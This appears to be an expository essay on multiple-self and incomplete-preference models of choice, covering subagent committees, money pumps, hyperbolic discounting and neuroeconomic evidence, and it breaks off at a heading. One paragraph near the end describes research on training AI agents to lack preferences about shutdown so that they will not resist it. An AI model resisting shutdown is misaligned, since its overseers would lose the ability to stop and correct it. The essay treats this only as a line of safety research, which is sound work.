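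Two orderings can explain any pattern of choices among three options. Suppose a mouse prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and takes A when all three are available. The ordering A-B-C explains every choice except the one between C and A, and C-B-A explains that one. But the orderings may not correspond to anything in the mouse, and they don't predict what it will do next, because we matched an ordering to each choice only after seeing it.

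The number of orderings needed to explain a set of choices can still be informative. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also showed that as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the maximum number of orderings. If two orderings explain an animal's choices among 20 options, its behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary pattern. But a better theory would also specify when each ordering determines the choice.

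Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti provided such a theory in 2007. In their model, a chooser applies two criteria in a fixed order, using the first to draw up a shortlist and the second to choose from it. For example, a mouse might first reject any feeding site that is at least two levels less safe than another available site, then go to the remaining site with the most food.

| Site | Safety | Food |
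|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The mouse chooses A over B and B over C because the safety differences are too small to matter, so it picks the site with more food. It chooses C over A because A is too dangerous by comparison. So the model can produce a cycle. If all three sites are available, the mouse rejects A because it is too dangerous compared with C, and then chooses B because it has more food than C.

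The model rules out other patterns. If an option beats every other option in pairs, the chooser must also take it when all of them are available. An animal that took A over B and A over C, but B from all three, would refute the model. A chooser that takes A over B in a pair and A from a large menu also can't take B from a smaller part of that menu that contains both. We can test these predictions without knowing what the two criteria are, provided that the criteria and their order stay the same.

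Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied models in which each self has a utility function and a rule, which may depend on the menu, combines these functions. They measured how far a set of choices departs from those of a single utility maximiser, and worked out how much of this inconsistency a given number of selves can explain. For a broad class of rules, five selves for each "mistake" are generally enough to explain the choices. A theory that allows unlimited selves is therefore very hard to refute, even if it specifies the rule.

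Researchers can limit a theory more strictly by identifying the subagents before they observe the choices. May specified three criteria and explained the cycles by a majority among them. This explanation fits cycles in one direction but not the other. Similarly, the lesion experiments distinguished a rat's planner from its habit controller. A theory that attributed the rat's choices to these two controllers could not add a third whenever the rat did something unexpected.

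## Preferences with gaps and the committee model

When a mouse's hunger, thirst and fear settle each comparison by majority, their rankings of three feeding sites can produce a cycle. Suppose instead that the mouse moves to another site only if all three processes rank it above the current one. This rule can't produce a cycle, because if every process ranks A above B and B above C, every process also ranks A above C. But it may leave some pairs of sites unranked. With the rankings that produced the cycle, each possible move is to a site that at least one process ranks lower, so the mouse stays wherever it starts.

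Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of options unranked. A chooser with such preferences fails the condition of having one stable ordering, which must be complete. The chooser could still have a single valuing process that sometimes fails to rank two options. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such gaps harm the chooser.

### Being torn and being indifferent

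Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may have no preference between them. She might be indifferent, meaning that she regards them as equally good, or her preferences might have a gap. A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by £1,000 a year, and she prefers law with the raise to law without it. If she had been indifferent between law and music, she would now prefer law with the raise to music, because anything better than law is also better than whatever is exactly as good as law. So if she still has no preference between the two careers, she was not indifferent, and her preferences have a gap.

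People can choose between options without ranking them. Someone torn between two careers can toss a coin, and the result doesn't show which she ranks higher. This weakens a common defence of completeness, that people always choose something in the end. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation always holds in at least one direction, because nobody can prefer each of two options to the other. But the torn person's preferences make it intransitive. She doesn't prefer law with the raise to music, and she doesn't prefer music to law. Transitivity would then require that she not prefer law with the raise to law without it, but she does.

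A defender of complete preferences can reply that the chooser has a complete ranking but doesn't know it precisely. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists ordinary reasons a comparison may fail, such as unclear options, lack of time and the effort of working out the answer. More thought might remove some of these obstacles, so the small-improvement test reveals a gap in her current preferences that she might later close.

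Another reply is that people's answers fluctuate at random around a complete ordering. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) objects that the answers also change systematically with how the options are presented. This is good evidence against purely random fluctuation but weaker evidence for gaps, because a misleading presentation could distort a complete ordering as well as fill a gap in an incomplete one.

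Economists can also use a whole population's choices to look for gaps in people's preferences. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, which allows for options that people cannot compare. They show that an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside factor unrelated to people's tastes) can allow researchers to reject the hypothesis that everybody's preferences are complete. Doing so would show that some people have gaps, but not which people. They apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections.

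### A set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent the torn person's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If law and music had the same number, law with the raise would have a higher number than music. But several utility functions together can do it. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness, and in 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the result in a form that economists now often use. It applies to preferences among gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the preferences are transitive and satisfy two other standard axioms, independence and continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that:

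X ≽ Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y

The chooser prefers X to Y if at least one function gives X a higher value and none gives Y a higher value. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, the two are unranked.

Suppose law pays £60,000 and scores 2 for fulfilment, while music pays £30,000 and scores 8. Let utility be salary in thousands of pounds plus w times the fulfilment score, where w is the value of one point of fulfilment in thousands of pounds. The torn person has no settled value for w, only a range from 3 to 8.

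| Career | Utility if w = 3 | Utility if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 66 | 76 |
| Law with a £1,000 raise | 67 | 77 |
| Music | 54 | 94 |

Some functions in the set rank law above music and others rank music above law, both before and after the raise. This gap in her preferences would close if the firm raised its offer by £18,000 or more, because no function would then rank music higher, and she would prefer law.

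An agent's beliefs can be imprecise as well as her tastes. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms covering both beliefs and tastes, and again obtained a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

The representation has an odd consequence for gambles. Suppose that one function gives law 10, music 0 and teaching 4, while another gives law 0, music 10 and teaching 4. All three careers are unranked. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the chooser prefers the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) rejects this preference because it violates the principle of Negative Dominance, which holds that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first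 to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it proposes giving up independence. If that is right, a set of utility functions may still describe which careers a person leaves unranked but be wrong about how she should gamble on them.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

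In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth treats the set of functions as a committee. He imagines somebody who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If this person has a pizza with just one of the two toppings, they keep it rather than trade it for the other. They are not indifferent, because an indifferent person would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

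A committee of two would behave the same way if both members had to agree to every change. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushroom.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A member vetoes any change that lowers its own score. The committee therefore accepts a change from plain to mushroom, which leaves the pepperoni member no worse off, but rejects one from pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles among a finite number of options. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. It is one for a complete ordering and two for the pizza preferences.

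The veto adds a rule for what to do when options are unranked, which the set of utility functions lacks. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar rule from economics, Truman Bewley's assumption of inertia, under which a chooser leaves a default option only for something it prefers. Its choice therefore depends on what it had before. An observer who saw it keep pepperoni one day and mushroom the next might wrongly conclude that its preferences had reversed.

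Wentworth argues that this dependence on the past is normal in markets. Suppose a market consists of one trader who likes tea and another who likes coffee. If the tea drinker is much richer, the market as a whole will give up coffee to get tea. If the coffee drinker is much richer, it will do the opposite, even with the same total amounts of both. Since the distribution of wealth affects what the market does, no utility function over the totals can describe it. The market also doesn't prefer one distribution to another, because whoever would lose from a change would refuse it.

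He then suggests that people are similar. Human behaviour seems to depend heavily on its history, so he hypothesises that it approximates a committee's choices "in most situations". Natural selection and competition tend to eliminate choosers that others can exploit, and a committee without cycles is hard to exploit. He thinks those pressures don't require a chooser to ignore its past.

This is thin evidence about people. A single utility function that included the effort of changing would also make someone stick with what they had. The mice that Richman and colleagues observed usually repeated their last choice, as a committee would, but they sometimes switched to food while still thirsty, which a thirst process with a veto should have prevented. A reader of *Why Subagents?* commented that unanimity suits a unified mind better than one in which groups of subagents fight for control. Another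 replied that only the subagents strong enough to block a given decision need to agree. This is more realistic, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test unless we can say in advance which subagents are strong.

### Whether the members exist

The committee theorem can't show whether a person has parts like these, because a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, whatever produced them. For example, if someone had never compared law with music, or had run out of time to do so, two members could perfectly represent the resulting gap in their preferences.

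The same preferences also fit more than one committee, so nobody could tell from the pizza choices which committee was inside the agent. Suppose one member ranks the pizza with both toppings first, then pepperoni, mushroom and plain, and another has the same ranking but with mushroom above pepperoni. They agree to exactly the same changes as the first committee, even though each of them likes both toppings and each member of the first committee cared about only one.

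In this model, a "subagent" is a feature of the mathematical description and need not be a physical part of the agent, just as a utility function need not be a quantity in the brain. Petersen, a critic of Wentworth's later argument, similarly distinguishes building a group out of several agents from building one agent whose single preference relation is incomplete (*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, 2023).

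Further evidence could show that the committee members are real. If a particular circuit vetoed giving up pepperoni, silencing it should make a person willing to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and the gap in their preferences should disappear. The lesion experiments on rats provide this kind of evidence for separate controllers, but not for members with different tastes. Wentworth imagines a computer inspecting a complete map of a brain's connections, and bets that it would find several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single optimiser.

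### How a gap can lead to a loss

Call law with the raise A+, law without it A, and music B. The chooser prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. She has A+, and somebody offers her B in exchange. She may accept, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. Somebody then offers her A for B, and she may accept that for the same reason. She ends up with A, which she thinks is worse than A+, although neither trade went against her preferences.

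In a money pump based on a cycle, the chooser prefers every exchange, but here she could have refused both exchanges. Petersen calls this kind of pump non-forcing, because her preferences permit the loss without compelling it. Gustafsson nevertheless uses such a pump to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility theory, so those arguments depend on this one.

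Wentworth's committee avoids this loss because one member would veto the exchange of A+ for B. But a veto can also prevent a gain. Suppose the committee has A and can exchange it for B, and then B for A+. It refuses the first exchange, so it keeps A when it could have had A+.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth changed his mind because of this missed gain, and he credits Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with persuading him that a committee has a reason to close its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* with the example of a pizza they have to share.

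| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the only way to get from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, John will veto the first exchange and David the second. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto the first exchange and David agrees not to veto the second. Their joint preferences are now complete, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

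The contract may be a bad deal for one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose they start with mushroom on a quarter of evenings and can exchange it for anchovy. On the other evenings, they start with anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. (These frequencies are invented.) Without a contract, John's average utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy on a quarter of evenings and pepperoni on the rest. John's average rises to 2.5, but David's falls to 2.25, so David wouldn't sign.

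Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw decide, when the two sign, whether David gives up his veto. If the probability that he does is one-third, they should expect to exchange mushroom for anchovy on a quarter of evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on another quarter. Anchovy is then as common as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. John's expected average is 1.5 and David's is 2.75, so both gain.

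Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case in which a chooser prefers one option to another and a third is unranked against both. They call this pattern strong incompleteness, and the small-improvement test is used to detect it. If a chooser's gaps never form this pattern, we can treat unranked options as ties and represent the preferences with a single utility function. If the gaps do form it, the committee's members can gain by contracting with one another. They conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable.

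They acknowledge several weaknesses. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is strange for a single chooser. It would make sense if something else set the preferences in advance, and they give evolution as an example. They also assume that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come. Members who disagreed might find no probabilities acceptable to both.

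Readers of *Why Not Subagents?* added other objections. One asked about two people dying on a desert island when a rescue boat can take only one. Each would refuse a contract that left them to die, and no later exchange could reverse a death. Another pointed out that contracts can be expensive to make, and that rational traders with private information can't always reach an agreement that would benefit both. That problem matters more for people in a market than for the parts of a brain. In a brain, it isn't clear how one circuit could make a promise to another, or what would enforce the promise.

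### Rules that avoid the loss and keep the gap

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had argued earlier in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that money pumps don't show that capable artificial agents must have complete preferences. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one rule for choosing when preferences have gaps. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the chooser never makes a sequence of exchanges if another available sequence would end in something better on at least one of its utility functions and no worse on the others. It picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

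Under this rule, someone who has A+ may exchange it for B but will not then exchange B for A, because she could have kept A+. Someone who has A, and knows that B can lead to A+, will exchange A for B and may then take A+ or stay with B. Neither ends up with something worse than she could have had, and both still have a gap between A+ and B.

The rule requires foresight or a good memory. Thornley argued that a chooser without foresight would also have no reason to complete her preferences, because she would never learn of her loss. If she took A without knowing that B would have led to A+, she would be like someone who failed to buy a winning lottery ticket.

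Wentworth replied that a chooser can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answered that the chooser can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose that after taking B, she has a 50% chance of being offered A+ and would accept it with probability p. Taking B is then a gamble that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. She can compare this gamble with A, and if her preferences don't rank the two, she may take either without doing worse by her own standards.

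Thornley also questioned how much an outside force like evolution would gain by closing the gap. Imagine a chooser without foresight who has to pick A or B. Half the time, B would have led to A+, so picking A is a mistake. The other half, A would have led to an improved version of B, so picking B is a mistake. If she picks A with probability p, her chance of a mistake is:

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

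The result is the same for every value of p, so always picking A is no better than picking at random. Closing the gap reduces mistakes only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

### Whether the gaps survive a series of choices

Following the Caprice Rule seems to close gaps in a person's preferences. Someone who has given up A+ for B will refuse A from then on, as if she preferred B to A. If every choice had effects like this, she might gradually come to behave as if her preferences were complete.

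Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He proposes a rule similar to Thornley's, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which a chooser picks among the acceptable plans but avoids any that was worse than another plan available earlier. He proves that a chooser who follows it never ends up with a plan that is worse than another available one, even if the results of its actions are uncertain. He then considers choosers who discover unforeseen opportunities. The rule closes no gaps in their preferences unless these opportunities contain new options, in which case it may close some, but he proves that there is a limit to this.

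The limit applies when options fall into separate classes and the chooser can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best options in the different classes then always remain unranked against each other. The torn person's careers don't divide this way, because she can compare law with law at an extra £18,000, and the better-paid law career with music, but not law at its original salary with music. The proof therefore has little bearing on ordinary gaps, which a large enough improvement would close.

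Petersen also denies that following a plan amounts to having a preference. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the hay. Wentworth was not satisfied with this, because he is concerned with how a chooser behaves after it has picked a plan, when it acts as though its preferences were complete.

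Repeated choices can distinguish a chooser with gaps in its preferences from one with a complete ordering. Let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of A and B. A chooser with gaps will sometimes take A+ and sometimes B when offered A, A+ and B. It will sometimes take A+ and sometimes B+ when offered A+, B and B+. No complete ordering allows both patterns. A chooser with a complete ordering that is willing to take either A+ or B from the first menu must rank them equally. It must then rank B+ above A+, so it should never take A+ from the second menu.

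In my example of the two careers, the dispute depends on what the chooser can know and do. Wentworth and Lorell's argument requires exchanges that recur often enough for averages to matter, and either a contract that the members can keep or an outside force that sets their preferences. Natural selection could be such a force for an animal that faces the same trade-offs throughout its life, so we might expect selection to close gaps between common foods, for example. Thornley and Petersen's argument requires a chooser that foresees its opportunities or remembers what it has turned down. People can do this to some extent, and they choose a career only a few times, so they may have the least reason to close their largest gaps.

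The argument began with artificial agents. Thornley wants to train them to have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they won't resist. A critic responding to *There are no coherence theorems* called completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) has since described one in theory. The agent has preferences between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown, but none between those of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It could therefore be very capable despite its gaps, but a proof about a designed agent is no evidence that people have similar gaps.

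### People as imperfect maximisers

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use gaps to criticise the way AI researchers model people. Many of these researchers assume that people approximately maximise a utility function, and they allow for mistakes with a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of choosing c ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, choices are completely random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option.

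This model can represent a torn person as equally likely to choose either career, but it cannot represent her as still torn after law comes with a raise that she clearly wants. In the model, the odds of choosing law with the raise over music equal the odds of choosing law with the raise over law without it, multiplied by the odds of choosing law without the raise over music. Suppose she would choose law with the raise over law without it 99 times in 100, and would choose law without the raise and music equally often. Multiplying 99 to 1 by 1 to 1 gives 99 to 1, so she should choose law with the raise over music 99 times in 100. If she still wavers, the model is wrong about her. A model in which people make more errors when options are very different could account for her wavering.

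Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, and that many utility functions would take far too much computation to maximise. A utility function can also explain any behaviour if there are no limits on what it can contain. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits the purchases. They cite experimental evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate descriptions of what people prefer. An economist could accept this and still use utility functions, since most models are approximate. How much the approximation matters depends on how large and common the gaps in people's preferences are, which the paper does not estimate.

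Their own proposal has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. She then tries to weigh the results against each other, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. For instance, she might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She can evaluate both countries for freedom and for security without finding a way to weigh the two against each other. Unlike members of a committee, the standards have no vetoes and make no contracts. The proposal also allows for habits, since a person can store the result of an earlier evaluation and act on it without repeating the process.

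This is close to Walasek and Brown's view that people compare options by different standards in different contexts. It also shares a weakness with theories that allow any number of selves, because a change in how someone weighs her standards could explain almost any choice after the fact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and do not claim that its argument is decisive.

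They do make one testable claim. They think people usually manage to weigh their values within a single role, such as parent or worker, so a utility function describes them well there, but may be unwilling to do so in general. If so, a small improvement to one option should settle most choices within a role and fewer between roles. An employee who can't decide between two shifts would take whichever paid slightly more, but a parent torn between a shift and a school play would remain torn if the shift paid an extra pound.

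## People whose preferences reverse over time

Some people rank two options clearly and then reverse the ranking as one of them draws near, unlike the parent torn between a shift and a school play, who has no ranking of the two. A review of the psychiatrist George Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* describes a drinker who plans in the morning to get something done that evening but by the afternoon would rather drink, even if he has learned nothing new in between.

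### How a nearer reward overtakes a larger one

Psychologists often describe such reversals with a hyperbolic discount curve:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, A is its size, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 0.2 a day, and the person can choose between £50 on day 10 and £100 on day 16.

| Day of judgement | Value of £50 on day 10 | Value of £100 on day 16 |
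|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/4.2 = 23.8 |
| 9 | 50/1.2 = 41.7 | 100/2.4 = 41.7 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/2.2 = 45.5 |

She prefers the £100 until day 9, when she values the two equally, and on day 10 she prefers the £50. Because £100 is twice £50, she prefers the £50 only when the extra six days more than double the number she divides by. They raise it from 3 to 4.2 on day 0, and from 1 to 2.2 on day 10.

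An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. She multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction d for every day of delay, so V = A × d^D. The £100 arrives six days after the £50, so on any day its value is 2 × d⁶ times that of the £50. If d is 0.9, the £50 and the £100 are worth 17.4 and 18.5 to her on day 0, and 50 and 53.1 on day 10, so she prefers the £100 throughout. If d is 0.8, she prefers the £50 throughout.

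Many economists use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The person values a reward available now in full, but discounts every later reward exponentially and also multiplies it by a fraction β. With β = 0.6 and d = 0.95, the £50 is worth 28.5 on day 9 and the £100 is worth 41.9. On day 10, the £50 is worth 50 and the £100 is worth 44.1. The preference reverses here too, but only when the smaller reward becomes available immediately.

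Someone could exploit these reversals. If the person starts with a claim to the £50, she will pay £1 on day 0 to exchange it for the £100, and another £1 on day 10 to change back. She ends up with her original claim and £2 less. Spurrett reports that economists have favoured exponential discounting largely because they worry about this kind of exploitation. Behavioural psychologists are more tolerant of hyperbolic discounters and see them as consistently seeking rewards, because they can predict what a person will do once they have measured her discounting parameter, k.

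Whether her ordering is stable depends on how we describe the options. If we describe them by delay, it never changes, because she always prefers £50 now to £100 in six days, and £100 in 16 days to £50 in ten. If we describe them by date, it reverses between day 0, when she prefers £100 on day 16, and day 10, when she prefers £50 that day. Dates are the better description here, because the plan she makes on day 0 is about the same £50 that she will be offered on day 10. She therefore lacks one stable ordering. But she may still have a single valuing process, since one formula produces all her choices. An agent can therefore lose a stable ordering even when no separate processes compete.

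### Interests that bargain

In *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2001) concluded that a person is more like a population of bargaining agents than a chain of command. He calls these agents interests, and each consists of the motives and behaviour that a particular reward supports. A drinker, for example, has a long-range interest in working and a short-range interest in drinking, which dominate at different times. Neither can command the other. While the long-range interest is dominant, the drinker can pour away the whisky or promise a friend to stay sober, but he can buy more when the short-range interest takes over.

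Ainslie's account of willpower starts from the fact that temptations recur. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter faces three choices like the one above, ten days apart. On the day the first £50 is due, she can compare the three smaller rewards as a group with the three larger ones.

| Choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 45.5 |
| Second | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| Third | 10 | 16.1 |
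| Total | 76.7 | 85.4 |

The smaller reward is worth more in the first choice alone, but the larger rewards are worth more in total. If she adopts a rule that settles all three choices together, she will wait. Ainslie calls this bundling. It doesn't change what an exponential discounter chooses, because the larger reward is worth the same multiple of the smaller one in each choice and therefore in total.

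Nothing obviously ties the three choices together, though. After taking the first £50, she could still wait on the next two occasions. Ainslie answers that people predict their own behaviour partly from what they are doing now. If she gives in today, she will expect to give in next time, so today's choice is a test case for the rest.

We can work out how strong this expectation has to be. Suppose that if she takes the £50 today, she expects to take the smaller reward on both later occasions. If she waits today, she expects to wait on both with probability p, and otherwise to take both smaller rewards. Waiting today loses 50 − 45.5 = 4.5. Waiting on the later occasions would gain 39.9 − 26.7 = 13.3. She should therefore wait today if 13.3p is greater than 4.5, or if p is more than about 0.34.

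If she starts out confident that p is 0.5, she waits, and this gives her reason to stay confident. If she starts out thinking it is 0.2, she takes the £50, and this confirms her low opinion of herself. The same person facing the same rewards could therefore settle into either pattern. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, accepts that, as a result, knowing someone's incentives is not enough to predict a unique set of preferences. But he argues that his account needs no separate faculty of will and no brain centres with incompatible goals.

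In the same paper he prefers the pure hyperbolic curve to the quasi-hyperbolic one, partly because it stays relatively high at long delays, so distant rewards can still contribute to a bundle. With the settings above, £100 due in a year is worth about £1.35 on the hyperbolic curve and practically nothing on the quasi-hyperbolic one. But with a daily fraction much closer to 1, the quasi-hyperbolic curve could be the higher one. Even with the original settings, bundling the three choices on the quasi-hyperbolic curve makes the larger rewards win by 86.3 to 78.7.

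### One agent or a truce

A person who keeps such a rule for years behaves in many ways like a single agent. Her choices fit a stable preference for the larger rewards, and she can make plans that depend on it. But the rule has not changed what she would prefer if she considered any one choice alone. She keeps it because each time she is tempted, the rewards she expects from keeping it outweigh the temptation.

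The two descriptions predict different choices at the end of a series. If she has a stable ordering that puts the £100 first, she will wait then too. If she has only a truce, she should take the £50, because no later choices depend on it and 50 is more than 45.5. If she can foresee this, the truce may fail earlier. She knows that she will give in on the third occasion whatever she does on the second, so she has no reason to wait on the second, and then none on the first. Game theorists find the same unravelling in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In practice people seldom know which temptation will be their last, so a truce can hold for a long time.

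Exceptions create a similar problem. Somebody who has given up drinking may decide that her birthday doesn't count. If she can believe this without expecting to make other exceptions, she no longer sees the later rewards as depending on this choice, and she will drink. "Never drink" is easier to keep than "drink moderately" because it is obvious when she has broken it. The same mechanism can make people too rigid. A dieter may refuse a harmless slice of cake at a wedding because she fears that eating it would be a sign she will break her diet tomorrow. Ainslie says his theory also explains pathological over-control.

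On balance, "truce" describes Ainslie's model better. Her choices can fit one ordering, but only while her expectations hold. If those expectations change, her choices can reverse even though the rewards and delays stay the same. On a rival account, such as Bratman's theory of plans, the plan itself could be a reason to wait.

### Planners and doers

Economists had divided the person into parts before Ainslie's book, but they disagreed about what the parts were. Robert Strotz, writing in 1956, treated them as the same person at different dates. Each has her own ranking of what should happen from then on, and only the present one can act. Strotz saw two sensible responses. The present self can commit herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or she can choose the best plan that her later selves will follow.

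The second response can change what she does today. Suppose that on day 0 our discounter can also sign up for £40 on day 5, if she gives up the other two rewards. The £40 is worth 40/2 = 20 to her. If she believes she will hold out for the £100, she turns the offer down, since 23.8 is more than 20, but later reverses and takes the £50 on day 10. If she predicts her reversal, she compares the £40 with the £50, which is worth 16.7 to her now, and signs up.

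Thomas Schelling described two selves who take turns being in charge and often disagree about the same habit. One wants healthy lungs and throws away the cigarettes, and a few hours later the other searches the house for one. He was interested in the tactics each uses against the other, such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room. In Strotz's account, yesterday evening's self no longer exists, whereas Schelling's smoker can return every night with the same aims. Schelling also doubted that an outsider could always say which self was the true one.

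In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as one planner that cares about the person's whole life and a series of doers that each care only about the present moment. They compared the planner to the owner of a firm and the doers to its employees. The planner can change a doer's incentives, for example by making it feel guilty about spending, or remove some of its options, for example by putting money into a pension that the doer can't touch. A doer left to itself would always take £50 now over £100 in six days, because it gives the later reward no weight.

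Thaler and Shefrin's planner has its own stable preference ordering, so it is the closest thing to a straightforward agent in any of these models. The whole person would be a straightforward agent only if the planner always controlled the doers without effort or loss, and then the model would not need the doers. Ainslie's model has no planner. The long-range interest is one of the interests that bargain with each other, and it has influence only because the rewards it leads to are large. His model needs fewer assumptions because it derives self-control from the same discount curve that produces temptation, whereas Thaler and Shefrin have to assume an extra part with the power to restrain the others.

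These models can predict much the same behaviour. Under all of them, somebody might pay for a commitment device, such as a savings account with penalties for early withdrawal, so we can't tell from the popularity of such devices which model is right. We might be able to tell from evidence about the brain, because planners and doers could correspond to separate valuation processes.

### One brain system or two

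In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported such a division. They scanned the brains of 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from nothing to six weeks. Several regions closely connected with dopamine cells, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was money that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in all the choices. When people chose a larger, later sum over money that day, these lateral regions were more active than the dopamine-related ones.

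McClure and colleagues matched the two sets of regions to the two parts of the quasi-hyperbolic formula, with one system giving extra weight to immediate rewards and the other discounting all rewards steadily. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the experiments to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

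The first experiment confounds immediacy with value, because a reward is worth more when it is immediate. Someone with a k of 0.02 a day who is choosing between $20 now and $40 in 30 days values the options at $20 and $25. Postponing both by 30 days lowers those values to $12.50 and $18.18. A single region that tracked value would therefore be more active in the first choice, even if it treated immediate and delayed rewards the same way.

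Kable and Glimcher tested this possibility in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They first measured how steeply each of ten people discounted delayed rewards. The rates differed greatly between people but were fairly steady from one session to the next, so Kable and Glimcher could calculate what a delayed reward was worth to each person. They then varied the delayed reward while keeping the immediate one the same. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the delayed reward. These regions largely overlap with those that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the system for immediate rewards.

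This is strong evidence against a system that responds only to what is available now, but it doesn't exclude other ways that brain regions could divide the work. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012), a review, found no agreement about what each region contributes to choices over time. More recent work suggests that other regions influence a shared value signal. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) used brain stimulation to study a region towards the back of the head, and proposes that this region helps people wait by focusing their attention on what will happen to them later. A planner could then be a source of information for one valuation process, with no ranking of its own.

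In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie gave ten people between 576 and 720 choices each and reported behaviour that fitted neither standard theory nor models of inner conflict. Kable and Glimcher (2010) later questioned the hyperbolic discount curve in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*. They proposed that people discount a reward from the time the soonest available reward arrives, not from the present.

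In the example with £50 and £100, their proposal removes the reversal. On day 0 the soonest reward is the £50, so the person treats it as having no delay and the £100 as having a delay of six days. Their values are then 50 and 45.5, and she prefers the £50 from the start. But the proposal seems to introduce another inconsistency. If she is also offered £5 immediately, the delays for the £50 and £100 become 10 and 16 days. The £5, £50 and £100 are now worth 5, 16.7 and 23.8 to her, so she prefers the £100. A reward that she doesn't want has changed her choice between the other two, as the decoy flower did for the hummingbirds.

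Some people may not calculate a discounted value for each reward. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) found that people vary in whether they compare options as wholes or feature by feature. Someone who asks only whether an extra £50 is worth an extra six days will give the same answer on day 0 and day 10, because neither difference has changed.

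### Danes who wait

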